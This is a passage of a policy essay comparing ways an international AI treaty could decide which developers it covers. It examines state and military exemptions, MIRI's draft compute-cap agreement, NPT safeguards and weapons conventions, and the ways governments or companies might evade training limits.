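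For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour rather than capabilities. An AI treaty could ban a certain kind of cyberattack, whoever built the model used in it, without restricting training. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That would defeat the purpose of a treaty based on the belief that some models are too dangerous to train at all.

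### Treaties bind governments more easily than companies

A government that signs a treaty can order its own ministries to comply. It usually needs a domestic law to bind a company, and its legislature may refuse to pass one. A cautious government may therefore want to commit only its own ministries.

This was part of the American position at the Council of Europe. Hoxtell reports that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, for instance by executive order. Its negotiators didn't want the treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. They wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and shouldn't use AI, which they thought was the most realistic basis for consensus.

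A cap that applied only to governments would miss most of the developers it was meant to restrain, even before any state moved its work into a company. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that private industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, and the leading American developers are still private.

Governments can also promise to regulate companies. The EU could do so because it had written the AI Act, so the United States' difficulty in making the same promise came from its laws at the time. The US government can act quickly against a developer when it has the legal power, as its export-control order to Anthropic showed, but capping training inside the United States might well require a new statute.

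A delay would deal with this better than an exemption. A treaty could bind state laboratories at once and give each party two years to pass a law covering companies. States would still have a reason to move projects into companies during those two years, so the treaty should also keep applying the rule for state laboratories to any project moved to a company.

Trager and colleagues propose another way to hold governments responsible for companies. They would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than firms. It would check whether a country's rules for AI developers met an agreed minimum standard and whether the country enforced them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make governments less afraid that foreign inspectors would take their leading developers' secrets.

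Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. This would give a government a commercial reason to pass the domestic law that the American negotiators lacked.

Under either arrangement, the need for domestic legislation affects how and when a treaty reaches companies, but it does not justify exempting them permanently. It also does not justify exempting a government's own military laboratories, because those are the developers the government can bind most directly.

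### Starting with civilian AI

The certification scheme also exempts some AI. Trager and colleagues treat AI as civilian unless a developer builds it "under the direct authority of the state" for a sensitive purpose, such as military or intelligence work. A system must therefore meet conditions on both owner and use to be exempt.

They see military AI as risky, writing that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between firms, and that states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. They would still leave it until later because they expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and military arms control to be slow. Civilian regulation can borrow from existing bodies, such as those for aviation and shipping, and governments could later use what they learned in talks about military systems. *Proposing an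 International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, adds that AI built by states for military or intelligence purposes will probably need to be regulated differently.

The 2023 report also describes the line as based on the "application context" of the technology. This sounds like a test of use alone, and it would classify some developers differently. The examples below are invented.

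| Developer | Under the definition | Under a test of application context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence ministry laboratory that builds a targeting system | Exempt | Exempt |
| Company that builds a targeting system under contract | Probably covered, unless the contract puts it under the state's direct authority | Exempt |
| State laboratory that builds a model for hospitals | Covered | Covered |
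| State laboratory that builds a general-purpose model for every ministry, including defence | Unclear | Depends on each use |

Requiring both conditions protects fairly well against relabelling by companies. A developer with a small defence contract would remain covered, because a customer doesn't normally have direct authority over its supplier. The hospital laboratory would also remain covered, because state ownership alone isn't enough for an exemption.

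A state-run general-purpose model is much harder to classify. Trager and colleagues define frontier AI partly by its usefulness across many tasks, so a frontier model rarely has a single purpose. A government could say it was building the model for its intelligence services and mention the other ministries later, because the exemption's definition doesn't require the sensitive purpose to be the only or main one. If drafters added the word "exclusively", as the EU did in the AI Act, the treaty would cover this project but still exempt a frontier model trained only for the army.

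The trade penalties might limit what a developer could gain from a false military label. If the certification standards treated any model inside an exported product as civilian, the state laboratory could use its model for defence but couldn't sell it abroad without meeting those standards. A company that depended on foreign customers would then have little reason to seek the exemption, though a ministry that wanted the model only for its own use would lose nothing by claiming it.

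Regulating civilian AI first means postponing rules for military developers, and that delay could change who leads the field. Trager and colleagues note that the private sector dominates "at least for now". If a treaty capped companies but not state laboratories, governments would have more reason to build frontier models themselves, and the most capable models might end up in laboratories the treaty didn't cover. Drafters could make the military exemption expire on a set date unless every party agrees to renew it, but a government that joined only because of the exemption might withdraw before that date.

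## What else could decide which AI development a treaty covers?

A treaty can ignore who owns a developer and base coverage on where the work happens, what the developer does or what the AI is for. Governments have long had weapons treaties that apply to both public and private bodies. Two draft treaties by researchers would limit training compute, and neither exempts state or military laboratories.

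### Making a state answer for private developers

What the jurisdiction-or-control formula requires a government to do about private laboratories varies from treaty to treaty.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections and accounting rules, known as safeguards. Like the treaty, the agency's model agreement for these countries, INFCIRC/153 (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), applies safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". A private fuel company is therefore open to inspection on the same terms as a state reactor. The government must also keep national accounts of nuclear material, so it has to collect figures from its companies. Article III(2), quoted in a United Nations (2000) working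 paper, forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply.

Article III's formula treats all owners alike, but it binds only some countries. The article's first paragraph begins "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party", as the preamble to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* shows, so the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have no such duty. An AI treaty that copied this might bind every country except those that already had frontier models, and a developer could escape by moving to one of them. The word "peaceful" also limits the formula, because it leaves some military uses outside safeguards, whoever carries them out.

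Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention has no such gap for military work. It requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development or possession of the weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, according to the text reproduced by the University of Oregon. A government could satisfy "prohibit" by passing a law, but to satisfy "prevent" it must also enforce that law against companies and its own agencies.

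The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government to ban prohibited activities by "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) anywhere on its territory and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The government must not permit such activities in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but this duty covers only people, not companies.

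IvS, a Dutch company that designed submarines for the German navy, had German engineers working in The Hague. If the Treaty of Versailles had banned submarine design and contained a clause like this one, with its duty to reach nationals abroad, Germany would have had to prosecute those engineers. It probably would not have done so, since its navy was supporting their work.

Article VI of the same convention applies to ordinary industry. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that a government must ensure toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, so it has to regulate companies that handle them for legitimate reasons. The AI equivalent would require governments to supervise large data centres before anyone had broken a rule.

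Governments can take a long time to pass such laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. According to the OPCW (2024), which oversees it, 131 of the 193 parties had fully extended their law to nationals abroad and seven had partly done so. In a slightly earlier OPCW (2024) count, 148 had full penalties for chemical weapons offences, six had partial ones and 39 had none. An AI treaty with a similar record would bind governments for decades before some of them could punish a company.

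Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. On the usual reading, a satellite company's breach counts as the state's breach even if the government enforced its rules diligently. Under the biological and chemical conventions, the government would be at fault only if it had failed to ban the company's work or to take proper steps against it.

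The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "national activities", and it assigns supervision to "the appropriate State Party" without explaining how to identify that state. An AI treaty would need to be clearer, for example by making a developer the responsibility of both the country where it is incorporated and the country where it trains its models.

The formula helps against relabelling because a government that complained about a foreign training run would only have to show where the run took place and how large it was. It wouldn't have to show that a ministry had ordered the run, which is the hardest fact to prove and the kind of question that divided trade adjudicators in the Hynix case. But the formula only determines which government is responsible. If the treaty banned "training by state laboratories", a government could be responsible for everything on its territory and still lawfully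 move the work into a company. To prevent this, the ban itself also has to apply regardless of who owns the developer.

### A limit on the activity: MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combine the formula with a ban of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

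Under Article I, no party may develop such a system, and each party "prohibits and prevents" its development within its borders and jurisdiction. A version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has "shall prohibit and prevent" instead, which is closer to the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Article IV uses training compute as a substitute.

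| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The government reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 spent on further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are far below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and MIRI's *Summary* estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. The draft would therefore stop every frontier developer from training its next model, so it is much stricter than a cap set above today's models. Its coverage rule would work the same way with a higher limit.

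Two of the definitions prevent disputes about what a developer was doing. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the other parties may assume that it was trying to create superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend a run by calling it logistics research. Operations count at their 16-bit equivalent or as the total actually performed, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

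None of the fifteen articles contains a military or state exemption. Article IV forbids each party to conduct a run above the limit or to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The same limit would apply if a ministry moved its project into a company or a company took a defence contract.

Two clauses still allow different treatment. One is Article IV(4), which lets the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These activities can include runs above 10^24. A company might describe a general-purpose model as a medical one to qualify. But the United States and China could each veto the exception, so persuading its own government would not be enough. The main danger is that the two governments might trade approvals for each other's doubtful projects.

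Article VII(5) allows less intrusive checks at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues give military and intelligence data centres as examples. They say inspectors must still be able to confirm that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites, and they admit that parties might see the different treatment as unfair.

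This brings back a mild form of the private-to-state route, because a company could move its training into a military data centre, where the same limit applies but inspections are lighter. If those inspections could not detect a run above the limit, the move would help the company almost as much as an exemption. A treaty could reduce this incentive by allowing lighter inspections only at data centres that do no work for commercial customers.

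An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), explicitly covers military laboratories by having governments prohibit "the civilian or military development" of AI systems above 10^24 operations. MIRI's general wording probably has the same effect, since drafters who want a defence exemption normally write one, as the Council of Europe did. Miotti's wording leaves less room for dispute, but a defence ministry would also notice sooner what it was giving up. His draft still requires only civilian developers to report evidence of dangerous AI development directly, and relies on governments to report for their military developers.

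### Five years on sixteen chips

The limit on training compute would have little effect if anyone could buy chips and train a large model unobserved. Article V of MIRI's draft therefore requires each party to place any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used for AI. Smaller groups can stay where they are, unmonitored. MIRI compares a group of 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

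The time that a training run needs is

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 of them perform 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Dividing 10^24 by that rate gives about 158 million seconds, or five years.

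Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The difference matters because a patient developer might accept two years but give up at five. If the ban worked, nobody else would overtake that developer in the meantime.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | Time to reach 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) |
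| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days |

A ministry or a large AI company could easily afford the extra chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. To finish the run in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, a developer would need about 293 of them, which would cost around $9 million at that price.

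The hard part is obtaining 293 chips, 18 times the limit for an unmonitored group, and running them together without anyone noticing. Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Under Article V, the parties would have to find and register existing groups of chips above the limit.

Under an owner-based exemption, a company could legalise the same training run by signing a defence contract or selling the state a majority stake in a small subsidiary. Neither change affects how fast 16 chips run, so under MIRI's draft a developer that wants to exceed the limit has to hide the training run.

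### Split runs, better algorithms and secret sites

A developer could hide a training run by spreading it across many sites. Suppose it puts 16 chips in each of 20 rented offices and connects them over the internet. If splitting the work didn't slow it down, the 320 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about three months. Inspectors would have to find this arrangement, but it would break the rules in MIRI's draft from the first day, whoever owned the offices, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single group.

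For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They also propose slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still run models for users but couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough for a large training run. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better ways of splitting training runs.

A developer could also split a training run over time by stopping just below 10^22 operations, calling the model finished and starting a new run from it, perhaps at another company. The draft limits each run but has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on one model. Its definition of a training run is broad, so inspectors could reasonably treat a chain of small runs as one process. Drafters should make this explicit, because otherwise several companies could each complete one unreported part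 of a banned run.

Better algorithms weaken the limit even if everybody obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model with 10^22 operations after a little over four years. It wouldn't have to report the run, which would take 16 H100s about 18 days. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a limit on computing power wouldn't by itself pause progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

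The parties could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues reject that and would instead restrict research into better algorithms. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but does not restrict research on specific applications.

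That distinction depends on purpose, so a laboratory could present a new general training method as a tool for medical diagnosis. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge research by interviewing people and reading their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, so this might be feasible at the frontier. Monitoring everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would be much harder, since they estimate that there are millions of such people.

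Secret sites are the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, which could finish a banned training run in about a month, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Chip records would help, but they would start out incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

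The draft binds American and Chinese military laboratories as strictly as start-ups. It allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, but every member of an executive council must consent to each one. At first, the council would consist only of the United States and China, so the two governments best able to run a secret project could each block inspections on their own territory.

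To make up for this, the United States and China would each carry out independent verification using their own intelligence services. All parties would have to protect whistleblowers, like the insiders who exposed Biopreparat, and offer them asylum.

### A military exemption with conditions: paragraph 14

If a government refuses to put its armed forces under a general limit, negotiators may have to offer a use-based exemption. In the nuclear safeguards system, paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a country remove nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use. This exemption has more conditions than the defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

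Such uses exist because the NPT does not ban all military nuclear work. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the treaty forbids making nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. A submarine's reactor is neither, so the treaty does not forbid it. Paragraph 14 doesn't mention submarines, but naval propulsion is the standard example of such a use. Australia and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, both plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

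The procedure in the FAS copy works as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to keep this material for peaceful uses only, and that it will not use the material for explosives while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
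3. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency must agree to each arrangement's timing, reporting and other procedures, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

Ownership makes no difference here, since a private shipyard and a naval base could both use the exempt uranium. A company can't claim the exemption by itself, because only the state can start the procedure. The condition about earlier promises also limits a government that wants to help a company, because the state can't reclassify uranium as military if a foreign supplier sold it for peaceful use only. An AI treaty could similarly keep chips sold for civilian use under monitoring even if a defence ministry takes them over.

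Paragraph 14 suspends inspections while leaving the ban on nuclear weapons in force. The IAEA knows how much uranium has left safeguards, but it can't check whether the material is really in a submarine. A state that lied about the use might have years to build a weapon before anyone expected the uranium back.

A similar clause for AI could let a government exempt a declared number of chips from monitoring for military work below the training limit. The other parties could at least calculate the largest training run those chips could perform. With H100s at 40 percent utilisation, 10^24 operations take about 29,000 chip-days, or roughly 80 chips for a year. An air force with 1,000 unmonitored chips would have, in a year, more than twelve times the computing power needed for a banned run. To be safe, the treaty would have to limit the allowance to a number too small for most military purposes,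 or require connections between the chips that are too slow for training.

Inspectors would also have trouble when the chips came back. The IAEA can measure returned nuclear material and compare it with the declared amount, but a government could return every chip and keep a model it had trained on them.

A use-based exemption also suits the NPT better than it would suit a cap on training. The NPT targets explosives, so a submarine reactor doesn't defeat its purpose, but a model that an army trained above the cap would defeat the cap's purpose.

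### How the four rules compare

In the table below, "place" means the jurisdiction-or-control formula. The entries assume that each rule stands alone, although a real treaty would combine several.

| | Owner | Use | Activity | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to the state-to-private route | Weak if states have stricter duties than companies | Strong, because the purpose stays the same | Strong, because the limit stays the same | Strong within the parties' territory |
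| Resistance to the private-to-state route | Weak if state developers are exempt | Moderate, because a company needs a government to call its work military | Strong | Strong within the parties' territory |
| What inspectors must establish | Who owns, controls and funds the developer | What the model is for, which may be secret | How much training compute each run uses, including at military sites | Where the work happens and which state controls the site |
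| Political cost | Low for governments that want to protect their own laboratories | Low to moderate, because armed forces keep their programmes | High, because armed forces and companies both lose freedom | Moderate, because governments must pass laws for companies |
| Evasion that remains | New shareholders, contracts or sponsors | A false or mixed purpose | Split runs, better algorithms and secret sites | Moving the work to a country outside the treaty |

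An activity rule and a place rule cover some of each other's weaknesses. The limit on training compute defines what is forbidden, and the jurisdiction-or-control formula makes each government responsible for enforcing the limit at home. To stop developers from moving abroad, MIRI's draft also creates a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement and, as a last resort, authorises cyber or military action against dangerous projects there. Many governments would find the power to take such action harder to accept than the training limit.

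The activity rule is most burdensome to verify at military sites, where inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to AI. But evading it by splitting a run or hiding a data centre requires chips, electricity and staff, all of which can leave evidence. A company that evades an owner-based rule by finding a new sponsor may leave only a lawful contract.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have political drawbacks, since it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it, so they also describe a gradual approach.

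At an early stage, the two countries would notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. If that duty applied to every developer, it would test an owner-neutral rule while demanding much less of each government than a ban, because each would have to disclose its military laboratories' largest runs but could still carry them out.
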